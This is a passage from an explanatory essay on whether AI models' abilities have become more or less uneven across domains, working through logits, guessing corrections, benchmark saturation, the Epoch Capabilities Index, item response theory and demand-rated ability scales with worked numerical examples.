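When scores are far from both the floor and the ceiling, models with similar averages can still differ in spread. *SuperGPQA* (2025) tests graduate knowledge in 13 broad disciplines. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest effort setting, averages 48.3% across them and DeepSeek-V3 averages 47.4%, but o3-mini's standard deviation is 6.7 points and DeepSeek-V3's is 3.6. Both score about 41% in agronomy, while in engineering o3-mini scores 56.4% and DeepSeek-V3 scores 47.2%. Neither a floor nor a ceiling can explain the difference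 in spread. Training a model to reason doesn't explain it alone either, since o1 is also a reasoning model and has a standard deviation of 3.9 points at an average of 59.4%.

Making a test harder can also change what it measures. Wang and colleagues rewrote MMLU by replacing key terms with nonsense words followed by definitions. Doing this in both the questions and the answers lowered GPT-4o's average from 84.5% to 69.5%. Although scores were then further below the ceiling, the spread across the four subject groups narrowed from 5.1 to 4.3 points. One plausible reason is that every subject now required the same extra skill of keeping track of the substituted words.

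The logit also has weaknesses. It is infinite at 0% and 100%, and close to either end a single question has a large effect. On a test of 100 questions, going from 98 right answers to 99 adds 0.70 logits, while going from 50 to 51 adds 0.04. Mistakes in the answer key can also distort comparisons between domains. If 2% of the answers in one domain's key are wrong and 8% in another's, a model that always knows the right answer will score about 98% and 92%. The logit gap is then 1.45, larger than in the example above, although the model's ability is perfect in both domains. Finally, a logit calculated from a total score does not reflect which questions were hard. The statistical models of latent ability described in a later section take this into account.

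### Floor effects and correction for guessing

Guessing similarly compresses differences between low scores. Suppose a model knows 2% of the answers in one subject and 5.2% in another, and guesses the rest from four options. The gap in what it knows is again 0.98 logits. But with guessing, its scores are 26.5% and 28.9%, a gap of 2.4 points, or only 0.12 logits. With 100 questions per subject, chance variation could easily exceed that difference.

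The standard correction for guessing rescales scores so that the score expected from guessing becomes 0 and a perfect score becomes 1. If p is the score and g is the score expected from guessing, the corrected score is (p − g) / (1 − g). With four options, g is 0.25, so GPT-3's 26% in college chemistry becomes about 1%, and its 69% in US foreign policy becomes about 59%. The correction widens the gap between its best and worst subjects from 43 points to about 57.

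Correcting for guessing matters most when a profile combines different kinds of question. In Brown and colleagues' tests, GPT-3 scored 49.4% when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and 29.2% at multiplying two-digit numbers. The higher score is no better than guessing, because the question has only two possible answers. The multiplication questions had no options to choose from, so nearly all of the 29.2% reflects ability.

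If all the tests have four options, however, the correction multiplies every standard deviation in points by 4/3, so it cannot change the trend. It does affect logits, as the MMLU scores show.

| Model | Spread in points | Spread in logits | Spread in logits, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, smaller version | 1.1 | 0.06 | undefined |
| GPT-3, full size | 5.6 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Gopher | 9.4 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
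| Chinchilla | 9.4 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 5.1 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Between the full GPT-3 and GPT-4o, the spread fell by 10% in points, rose by 68% in logits, and stayed the same in corrected logits. All three results come from the same eight scores. Corrected logits are the most defensible measure because they allow for both the floor and the ceiling, and they suggest no net change in MMLU unevenness between 2020 and 2024. But they aren't precise, since GPT-3's figure would have been 0.38 instead of 0.42 if it had scored one point higher in STEM.

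The correction also fails at the floor. The smaller GPT-3 scored 24.3% in STEM, slightly worse than guessing, so its corrected score is negative and has no logit, and the table has no value for it. Just above the floor, small differences in raw score become large differences in corrected logits. Going from 26% to 27% adds 0.71 corrected logits, about ten times as much as going from 45% to 46%.

The formula also assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, but test-takers often have partial knowledge. A model that could always rule out two of the four options, but had to guess between the other two, would average 50%. The formula would give the share of answers it knew as a third, although it knew none outright.

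### Too few tests cover every generation

Hardly any tests allow a fair comparison of GPT-3 with the newest models, because GPT-3 must have scored clearly above the floor and today's models must score clearly below the ceiling. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that most tests on which GPT-3 had a non-trivial score had saturated before GPT-5 came out. For example, o3 reached 93% on MMLU, and the smaller o4-mini reached 99% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Epoch AI therefore used one set of tests to compare GPT-3 with GPT-4 and another to compare GPT-4 with GPT-5, looking in particular for tests that the earlier model struggled with.

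That is a reasonable way to show that models improved, but it cannot track the spread of a single profile. Tests that suit one pair of models are often useless for the next, and swapping a test can change a profile even when the model hasn't changed. In the Llama 3 comparison, GPT-4o scored 89.1% on MMLU and 74.0% on MMLU-Pro. Replacing MMLU with MMLU-Pro would lower its knowledge score by about 15 points, which could make its abilities look either more even or less even, depending on the other scores in the profile.

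In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied how common saturation has become among 60 text-only benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone has achieved. If the top models have similar scores well below what is possible, they call it stagnation, because a new kind of model may pull ahead again.

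The saturation index compares a benchmark's best score with its fifth best. It equals exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the two scores divided by the gap's standard error (the amount of chance variation to expect in it). The index is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to chance variation, and close to 0 when it is large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks up to two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only eight benchmarks had private questions.

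The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they calculate it as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. MMLU has 14,079 test questions, so it counts as having about 119. If the best model scored 93% and the fifth best 91%, the index would be 0.72, which counts as high saturation. With the real number of questions, the index would be practically zero, because a two-point gap on a test that large is about six standard errors. When Akhtar and colleagues used the real numbers, the ranking of benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18.3% remained in the same category.

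For measuring spread, the square-root rule matters less than where the scores fall on the scale. Two models scoring 91% and 93% may be statistically distinguishable on a test that has little room left to show how far a strong domain is ahead of a weak one. Akhtar and colleagues also found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks, including contamination and wrong answers in the key, so some of the last few percentage points may not measure ability.

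*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, August 2026), a review, divides the recent history of testing into three eras. GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, was useful for about two years and MMLU for about four. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real faults in software, seems likely to be useful for about two. Kaliaperumal concludes that benchmarks are being replaced faster than before, but lifespans of two, four and two years are weak evidence of that. Scores on SWE-bench Verified did rise fast, from 49% in October 2024 to 97% in July 2026, though this series mixes developers' own results with independent ones.

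Kaliaperumal fitted a straight line to the logits of 14 such scores and estimated that the odds of fixing a fault had multiplied by about 5.8 each year. Suppose two domains improved at that rate, with one always a year behind the other. When the weaker domain was at 50%, the stronger would be at 85%, a gap of 35 points. A year later the scores would be 85% and 97%, and a year after that 97% and 99.5%. The gap would have fallen to about 2 points, although the weaker domain was still a year behind.

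## Evidence from statistical scales of ability

Examiners have long had to compare people who sat different tests. A score of 60% on a mathematics paper for ten-year-olds does not mean the same as 60% on one for sixteen-year-olds. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, addresses this by estimating each person's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In principle it could put GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra on one scale, although hardly any test suits both.

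### How item response theory works

The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each person an ability θ and each question a difficulty b on the same scale. The chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if their ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 27% if it is one unit below. Plotted against ability, the chance forms an S-shaped curve, steepest in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. The logarithm of the odds equals ability minus difficulty (θ − b), so one unit of ability is one logit.

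Suppose Ana gets half of an easy paper right and Ben gets half of a hard one right. A third group of students answers questions from both papers, and their log odds of a correct answer are two units lower on the hard ones. The hard paper is therefore two units more difficult, and Ben is two units more able than Ana. Without the third group, and with no questions common to both papers, any difference in ability between Ana and Ben would fit their marks equally well.

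Questions also vary in how sharply they separate strong test-takers from weak ones. Most applications therefore multiply θ − b by a slope. On a question with a steep slope, a small gain in ability near the question's difficulty greatly raises the chance of success.

### Fitting the Epoch index by hand

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same idea to AI models, treating a whole benchmark as if it were one question that a model can get partly right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula:

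score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They used average scores because many benchmarks have no question-by-question results. One drawback is that a benchmark counts twice if someone splits it into two.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention, and scores every other model relative to those two. The current version also gives a range of plausible values for each model.

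Three scores on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for the AIME competition, are enough to show how the fitting works. They come from data that Epoch AI published with an earlier version of the index.

| Model | Index | Actual score | Log odds | Score from the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | 7% | −2.59 | 7% |
| o1, medium effort | 140.8 | 73% | 0.99 | 73% |
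| GPT-5, medium effort | 150.0 | 87% | 1.90 | 98% |

Between the first two models, the log odds rise by 3.58 over 10.8 index points, a slope of about 0.33 per point. The log odds for o1 are 0.99, which at that slope puts it 3.0 points above the 50% mark, so the benchmark's difficulty is 140.8 − 3.0 = 137.8. GPT-5 is 12.2 points above that, so its log odds should be about 0.33 × 12.2 = 4.0, which corresponds to a score of 98%.

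GPT-5 scored 87%, 11 percentage points below its expected score. This gap is a residual, the part of a score that the formula does not account for. A line through the first and third models would instead have a slope of 0.22 and a difficulty of 141.5. GPT-5 would then fit perfectly, but o1's expected score would be 46%, 27 points below its actual score. The same three scores can therefore make either GPT-5 look weak at competition mathematics or o1 look strong. Fitting the line to many models makes it more stable, but a model's residual still depends on which other models are in the data.

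### Why a one-number scale has no spread

The formula gives each model a single ability, so it cannot represent a model as better at one thing than at another. A model's expected scores still differ between benchmarks, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and slope. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, and the ARC-AGI puzzles both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI.

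| Index value | Expected WeirdML score | Expected ARC-AGI score |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

In these raw scores, a 14-point lead in machine learning changes to a 13-point lead in puzzles, but these apparent strengths and weaknesses come entirely from the tests.

Converting scores to logits solves this only when the slopes are equal. The gap between two benchmarks is then α times the difference in their difficulties, which is the same for every model. The MMLU subject groups showed about the same spread in corrected logits for GPT-3 and GPT-4o. This is the expected result if a single ability rose while some subjects stayed harder than others, though it doesn't prove that there is only one ability. The spread of logits across subjects therefore combines the unevenness of the model's abilities with the differences in difficulty between subjects.

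One way to bring within-model spread back in is to keep the single ability and examine the residuals. A model whose residuals are all near zero has the profile expected at its level, and a model with large positive and negative residuals is unusually uneven. The other way is to give each model several abilities. With two, α(C − D) becomes a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d, where θ₁ might be mathematical ability and θ₂ visual ability, and a₁ and a₂ measure how much a benchmark draws on each. Both a₁ and a₂ would be sizeable for a geometry test with diagrams. This version can represent a profile directly, but it requires estimating many more numbers from the same scores.

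### How much one dimension leaves over

Ho and colleagues find that the single number accounts for an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The remaining 19–29% includes differences in how people ran the tests, but some of it is specialisation. On SWE-bench Verified, the software test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected from its overall capability and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks that combine text and images.

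Individual residuals can be large. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Opus 4.1 in its basic setting and o3-mini at medium effort have almost identical index values, 138.59 and 138.58, but they scored 40% and 64% on OTIS Mock AIME. A one-number formula with the slope of 0.33 fitted above would predict about 56% for both.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for patterns in what is left over. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variance between models as possible. The analysis then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variance as possible, and so on.

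The first component accounted for about half the variance. All its weights were positive and fairly similar, so it amounts to a general tendency to score well. The twelve largest ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4. The second component gave positive weights to tests of acting on a computer, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights to video understanding (−0.35), visual physics (−0.28) and FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26). It was named "Claudiness" because the five models highest on it were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Compared with components from random data, the second was only "borderline significant" and those after it looked like noise.

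Many models had no scores on many of the tests, so the analysis filled each gap with an estimate based on five similar cases. Such an estimate tends to be ordinary even where the real score would have been surprising, which probably hides some unevenness. The results also don't show that half of a typical model's performance is uneven, or that everything beyond two components is luck.

The share of variance left over also depends on how widely the models differ in overall ability. If the standard deviation is 12 points for models' overall ability and 4 points for their particular strengths and weaknesses, the general dimension accounts for 144 / (144 + 16), or 90%, of the variance. Among models released in the same season, the standard deviation of overall ability might be only 3 points. The general dimension would then account for 9 / (9 + 16), or 36%, even though each model was as uneven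 as before.

The same effect raises correlations between benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. Epoch AI cautions that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so sparse data covering a long period produce higher correlations. Models released in the same year can therefore have markedly different strengths and weaknesses even when the correlation over several years is high.

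More importantly for jaggedness, a weakness that all models share does not show up in the residuals. All six systems that Rasheed and colleagues tested read text in images well and did very badly on microscopy and pathology slides. In an index fitted to those results, the slides would count as a very hard benchmark, and none of the six systems would have an unusual residual. Only the much higher human score shows that the slides are hard for models in particular. Residuals measure how far a model departs from the typical AI profile, which may itself be very different from a person's.

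Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general dimension. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability improves performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate and rise together because developers work on all of them. Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases, though Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. If that explanation is right, a model's abilities could become more uneven as soon as developers invest in them less evenly.

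### Comparing mathematics with vision requires an anchor

A model's positions on two separately fitted scales, such as one for mathematics benchmarks and one for vision benchmarks, cannot be compared directly, because each scale has an arbitrary zero and unit. Adding 5 to every capability C and every difficulty D leaves C − D unchanged, and halving every C and D while doubling every slope α leaves α(C − D) unchanged. Neither change alters the predicted scores, so the data cannot determine the zero or the unit. Ho and colleagues fix both for their single scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. Comparing two separate scales requires some further link between them.

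In this invented example, an earlier model scores 1 on the mathematics scale and 0.5 on the vision scale, and a later model scores 3 and 1 on the same scales. The last two rows use two groups of people. Both groups average 0 in mathematics, with a standard deviation of 1, and 2 in vision, where the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first group and 0.2 for the second.

| Anchor | Earlier model (mathematics, vision) | Gap | Later model (mathematics, vision) | Gap |
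|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the two models at 130 and 150 | 130, 130 | 0 | 150, 150 | 0 |
| First group of people | 1, −3 | 4 | 3, −2 | 5 |
| Second group of people | 1, −7.5 | 8.5 | 3, −5 | 8 |

The spread is absent, growing or shrinking, depending on the anchor. The zero points affect the size of the gap between mathematics and vision. But as long as the same domain stays ahead, whether the gap grows depends only on the units, which determine how the gains in the two domains compare.

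The first row resembles the separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. Each index re-estimates models' capabilities from the benchmarks in its domain, then fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two models have no spread across the indices, whatever their real strengths. Epoch AI warns that the indices cannot show whether long-term progress differs between domains, because the scaling makes them all rise at the same overall pace. They can show a sudden jump in one domain, or a family of models moving from below to above expectation.

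A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 therefore does as well on mathematics benchmarks as would be expected of a model with a general index of 160, and less well than that on other benchmarks. The indices compare the model with other AI models, so the difference doesn't mean that it is better at mathematics than at vision in the way a person might be.

A group of people can anchor the scales if they all take the tests in both domains. The group's average sets the zero of each scale, and its standard deviation sets the unit. This is the z-score again, with the same difficulties in choosing a reference population. Researchers could also link the scales with shared questions, such as geometry problems posed once in words and once as a diagram. The drop in a model's log odds of answering correctly from the first version to the second would measure how much having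 to read the diagram lowers its performance, since the geometry is the same. But this covers only the part of vision that such problems involve. Researchers could also rate questions by how much of each ability they demand.

### The objection that benchmark data are only ordinal

Even a good anchor may not be enough to measure spread. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark data can show which of two models is more capable, but not by how much, which would make the data ordinal. Every measure of spread subtracts one score from another, so it needs an interval scale, on which equal distances represent equal amounts, as on the Celsius scale for temperature.

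Lewis mainly criticizes the index's use of an S-shaped curve. Because of that curve, the index counts going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark as the same gain in capability as going from 73% to 88%. A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% would make the first gain about one and a half times the second. The data hardly help in choosing between the two. In a comparison by Ho and colleagues that Lewis cites, the S-curve accounted for 86.4% of the variance and the straight line for 86.8%.

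The index also requires every benchmark's curve to have the same basic shape, though its position and slope can differ. Lewis doubts that tests as different as chess puzzles and science questions would all behave this way. If each benchmark can have its own rising curve, as in Mokken scaling, the results give only the order of the models, not the distances between them. Keeping the Rasch model's strict assumptions would produce proper intervals, but Lewis points out that these would be intervals in the odds of answering test questions correctly, which may not be proportional to the ability the questions are meant to test.

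Whether the spread appears to have narrowed can depend on the scale, even if both scales rank the scores in the same order. Suppose mathematics and vision are on one agreed scale, and an earlier model scores 130 in mathematics and 120 in vision, while a later one scores 150 and 145. The gap has halved, from 10 points to 5. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that when the index was launched, each 5-point gain roughly doubled the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. If the same conversion held in both domains, and 120 points corresponded to one hour, the results would be as follows.

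| Measure | Earlier model (mathematics, vision) | Later model (mathematics, vision) | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index points | 130, 120 | 150, 145 | 10 → 5 |
| Hours | 4, 1 | 64, 32 | 3 → 32 |
| Ratio of hours | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 4 times → 2 times |

All three rows rank the four abilities in the same order. The gap between the two domains widens greatly when measured as a difference in the hours of work a model can do, but narrows when measured as a ratio.

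When a new model improves on its predecessor in every domain, ordinal data cannot show whether the spread has narrowed. The range changes by the rise in the highest score minus the rise in the lowest. If both have risen, stretching the upper part of the scale enough will make the range grow, and stretching the lower part enough will make it shrink. The order of the scores can show that the spread has narrowed only when the later range lies inside the earlier one, for example 125 to 128 after 120 to 130. That requires the strongest domain to get worse, which is rare when developers replace one generation with the next.

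### Replies to the objection

Lewis concedes that the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad picture of progress. The index has a correlation of about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models, and a different curve would mostly change the finer distances. We can therefore be more confident that overall ability has risen enormously since GPT-3 than we can be about any change in spread, which depends on those finer distances.

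One reader commenting on the essay wrote that basically everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with it. Another argued that the index and the time horizon express the same thing in different units, so steady progress on one is exponential progress on the other. That supports using either to describe progress, but it doesn't settle which unit to use for measuring a gap. A third pointed out that even temperature scales involve choices, and that scientists keep the measures that predict the outcomes they need. Lewis had already addressed the comparison with temperature in the essay, arguing that thermometers filled with different liquids nearly agreed, whereas measures of AI differ in the basic shape of the trend.

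Epoch AI claims less for its index than many people who use it. Its *FAQ* says that absolute values are meaningless on their own but that comparisons between models are meaningful. It describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should "in theory" be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but adds that other things people care about may not be linear in index points. It also warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field. Ho and colleagues say the assumption that one number can capture a model's capabilities is false. They say they adopted it for simplicity and that versions with several dimensions would be worth building.

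The most useful reply is to choose a unit that suits a stated purpose. Log odds suit questions about how reliable a model is on a given kind of test, and hours suit questions about how much work it can take over. Both give a definite answer about spread, although neither is the true scale of ability. Lewis similarly recommends replacing broad claims about capability with specific questions and arguing about those.

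### Thin data before 2023

Item response theory can link tests even if no single model has taken all of them, but it cannot make up for missing scores. The study by Ho and colleagues has 1,324 scores, roughly seven per model, which cover about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. Seven scores may be enough to place a model on one scale, but they are very little evidence for estimating the spread of its abilities, particularly if several come from tests of the same kind.

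Ho and colleagues suggested that estimates for some early models are especially unreliable because the data are sparser. They estimated that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 by perhaps only half as much as GPT-5 improved on GPT-4, contrary to many people's impression. Lewis, who quotes the passage, thinks the relative size of the two improvements is an artefact of the method, and notes that the current index begins in 2023, at about the time of GPT-4.

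Harder tests do not fill the gap. A model with an index of 126 should get about 2% of the OTIS problems right, and one with an index of 115 about 0.05%, using the slope and difficulty fitted by hand above. On a hundred problems, both could easily score zero. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for differences between benchmarks. A domain index also needs at least two benchmarks from that domain, so a profile of five domains would need at least ten benchmarks.

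Estimates at the hard end of the scale are uncertain for a similar reason. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet done well on them. The mix of tests has also changed. According to Lewis, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones and concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. The general scale may therefore have tilted towards the strengths of reasoning models. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, but such a tilt would make a model that excels at mathematics and coding look more capable overall when it has actually become more uneven.

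## Evidence from questions rated by what they demand

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the questions were hard. The Epoch index separates the two using other models' scores on the same benchmark. A third approach rates each question by what it requires, before any model answers it. OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, shows why this helps. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 61.8% on its easy part and 13.3% on its hard part. This 48.5-point gap is within a single subject and reflects the difficulty of the problems more than any unevenness in the model.

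*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales for rating what a question demands. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five cover knowledge, from everyday life to the natural sciences. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes to answer. Each scale runs from 0 (no such demand) to 5 or above, with a written description and three example questions for every level. GPT-4o rated 16,108 text-only questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in *Nature* under the same title.

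To find one model's ability on one scale, they proceed as follows.

1. Keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the one of interest.

2. Calculate the share of right answers at each level of demand.

3. Fit a falling S-shaped curve to those shares.

4. Find the level at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's ability.

The first step keeps 3,785 questions for measuring the natural-science knowledge of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The model gets 62% of them right, and its ability score is 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions would lower its average below 40% but leave its ability score at 4.3.

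The calculation uses no other model's results, so a weakness that all models share appears as a low ability. In the Epoch index, the same weakness would only make the benchmark look hard.

### What a level means

A spread across the 18 scales is meaningful only if level 4 on one scale matches level 4 on another. Zhou and colleagues therefore base the levels on how many people can answer a question. A question is at level L if a group of 10^L people has a better than 95% chance of including at least one who answers it correctly. If a share p of all people can answer it, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^(10^L). Setting the chance to 95% and solving for p gives the share for each level.

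| Level | Size of group | Share of people who can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 95% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |
| 2 | 100 | 3% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.003% |

From level 2 upwards, each step makes success about ten times rarer among people. If a model has an ability of 5 in one area and 3 in another, about a hundredth as many people can match it in the first area as in the second. This comparison measures jaggedness in the strict sense without dividing by a human standard deviation that may be close to zero.

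The trend in levels can still differ from the trend in z-scores. If human skill follows a bell curve, levels 1 and 2 correspond to z-scores of about 0.6 and 1.9, and levels 4 and 5 to about 3.4 and 4.0. If two of a model's abilities rose from levels 1 and 2 to levels 4 and 5, the gap between them would stay the same in levels but shrink by more than half in z-scores.

The written descriptions don't obviously match these shares. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, summarises most of the knowledge scales as knowledge typically acquired in high school at level 3, undergraduate knowledge at level 4, and graduate knowledge or beyond at level 5. Far more than three people in a thousand have finished high school, and although many have forgotten what they learned, it's hard to believe so few could answer a typical level 3 question.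 The scale for the time a question takes works differently, with each level representing a roughly tenfold increase in working time.

A separate project by Romero and colleagues aims to anchor the levels in data from people worldwide, but the Policy Lab considered its extrapolation to the whole human population too fragile to use for now. The design therefore aims for a given level to mean the same on every scale, but nobody has yet confirmed that it does. If the rubric for one scale rates questions half a level too high, every model's ability on that scale will also be half a level too high, which changes the spread of every profile.

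### The profiles of 15 models

Zhou and colleagues tested six OpenAI models, five versions of Meta's Llama 3 and four small reasoning models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1. The OpenAI models cover the longest period.

| Model | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Babbage-002 | 10.2% |
| Davinci-002 | 15.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.4% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% |
| o1-mini | 77.0% |
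| o1 | 84.3% |

The table doesn't include the original GPT-3. Davinci-002 is a replacement that OpenAI released in 2023, though Zhou and colleagues list it at 175 billion parameters, the same size as GPT-3. Neither Davinci-002 nor Babbage-002 was trained to follow instructions, and both often repeated the question instead of answering it, so their low measured abilities partly reflect a failure to respond in the right way. The table also stops at o1, so it doesn't cover the models of 2025 and 2026.

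The models' ability profiles differ in shape. Knowledge depends mainly on a model's size, so the largest models do well on the knowledge scales and the small reasoning models do worse. Reasoning models are clearly better at logical and quantitative reasoning, picking out relevant information and understanding people's minds. Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* reports that newer models generally outperform older ones, "though not consistently across all abilities".

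Models with nearly the same overall score can have different strengths. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model answered 69.8% of the questions correctly and Llama 3.1 405B answered 68.3%, but more of the DeepSeek model's score comes from reasoning and more of Llama's comes from knowledge. Reasoning training clearly changes where a model's strengths lie. It may also widen the spread, depending on whether reasoning was already one of the model's strengths.

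Zhou and colleagues present the profiles as radar charts, which show shape well but cannot be read precisely enough to calculate a standard deviation. Even with exact values, the earliest models could not be compared fairly with the latest, because the method distorts the spread at both ends of the scale.

Low abilities bunch together just above zero because Zhou and colleagues calculate ability as the area under the fitted curve, starting from level 0. For a strong model, this area is almost exactly the level at which the curve crosses 50%. A weak model's curve may already be below 50% at level 0, but the area can't be negative.

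Suppose a weak model has three equally steep curves that cross 50% at −2, 0 and 2, and a strong model has three that cross at 4, 6 and 8, so the crossing points are equally spaced in both. If success falls by one logit per level, the areas under the curves are 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13 for the weak model and almost exactly 4, 6 and 8 for the strong one. The standard deviation of the areas is 0.84 for the weak model and 1.63 for the strong one. A model line could therefore seem to become about twice as uneven merely by moving up from the bottom of the scale.

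No question is rated above 5, so any ability above 5 is an extrapolation. Suppose a model gets 95% right at level 2 and 80% at level 5. A curve through those two points crosses 50% at level 7.7. If the model got 85% right at level 5 instead, the curve would cross at 9.3. Five more percentage points on the hardest questions would raise the estimated ability by 1.6 levels. Zhou and colleagues stabilise the fit by assuming that success is zero at an imaginary level 20, but this would hardly affect either curve, since both are below 2% there.

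The Policy Lab extended the comparison to 21 models, none of them from Anthropic. It merged the 18 scales into ten groups and tracked the best score to date in each. All ten trends have passed level 5, and a straight line fits every group well except attention and scanning. The Policy Lab regards this as mild evidence that no ability is permanently stuck. The result is weaker evidence about spread, because the best scores in different groups can come from different models, and merging the scales hides any unevenness within a group.

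### Testing the ratings

Everything in this method depends on GPT-4o's ratings. Five people rated a sample of questions independently, then discussed their differences and agreed on a level for each. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index on which 1 is perfect and 0.7 is generally considered good. Agreement averaged 0.83 among the people's independent ratings and 0.86 between GPT-4o's ratings and the people's final ratings. In the index's usual form, 0.86 on a six-level scale means that ratings scatter by about 0.6 of a level. Agreement with GPT-4o was lowest on the scale for applied sciences, such as medicine and law, at 0.75, which means a scatter of about 0.9 of a level. Differences of less than a level between two abilities are therefore hard to interpret, particularly because raters may share a bias that the index can't detect.

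GPT-4o rated the questions and was also one of the models tested, which may make the evidence circular. Its successes and failures were easier to predict from the ratings than those of any other model. But they were also the easiest to predict with two methods that used only the text of the questions, so the ratings are unlikely to be the reason.

The ratings help predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a program to forecast success from the demand ratings and a measure of how easily a question can be guessed. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance of success about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The program's score fell to 81% on kinds of task it had not seen before and to 75% on entirely new benchmarks.

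That is good evidence that the ratings describe something real about the questions, but not that there are 18 separate abilities. In a follow-up test, Zhou and colleagues used only six of the 19 inputs, and accuracy generally fell by just one to three points. Demands tend to occur together, so a few of them provide most of the information. The scale for learning and abstraction, for example, correlates above 0.8 with two others. When a question rates equally high on two scales, the method uses the same answer to estimate both abilities, which pulls the two estimates together.

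A more serious bias would make a very uneven model come out more even than it is. The Policy Lab gives the example of a model with an ability of 6 in formal sciences, such as mathematics, and 1 in natural sciences. Given a question at level 4 in formal sciences and level 3 in natural sciences, the model will probably fail because it doesn't know the natural science. Since the demand on formal sciences is higher, the method counts the failure against the model's strong ability and leaves the question out when estimating the weak one.

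Hard questions are also scarce on some scales. The curve for applied sciences uses 7,023 questions for most of the models, whereas the one for understanding other people's minds uses 343, with only 13 at level 5. A model with an even chance on each of those 13 will get between four and nine right about nine times in ten. Zhou and colleagues urge caution about this scale. Reasoning models appear to have made some of their largest gains on it, but the small number of questions makes that finding less secure than the gain in mathematics.

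Ratings can still correct a profile that mislabels its domains. Model announcements often cite GPQA, a graduate-level science test, as evidence of reasoning. In Zhou and colleagues' ratings, its knowledge demands reach the top levels, while its reasoning demands centre on level 3. The harder Diamond version requires more knowledge but not more reasoning. A profile that used GPQA for reasoning and MMLU for knowledge would therefore partly compare knowledge with knowledge, and could make a model look more even than it is.

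### Eight abilities for the workplace

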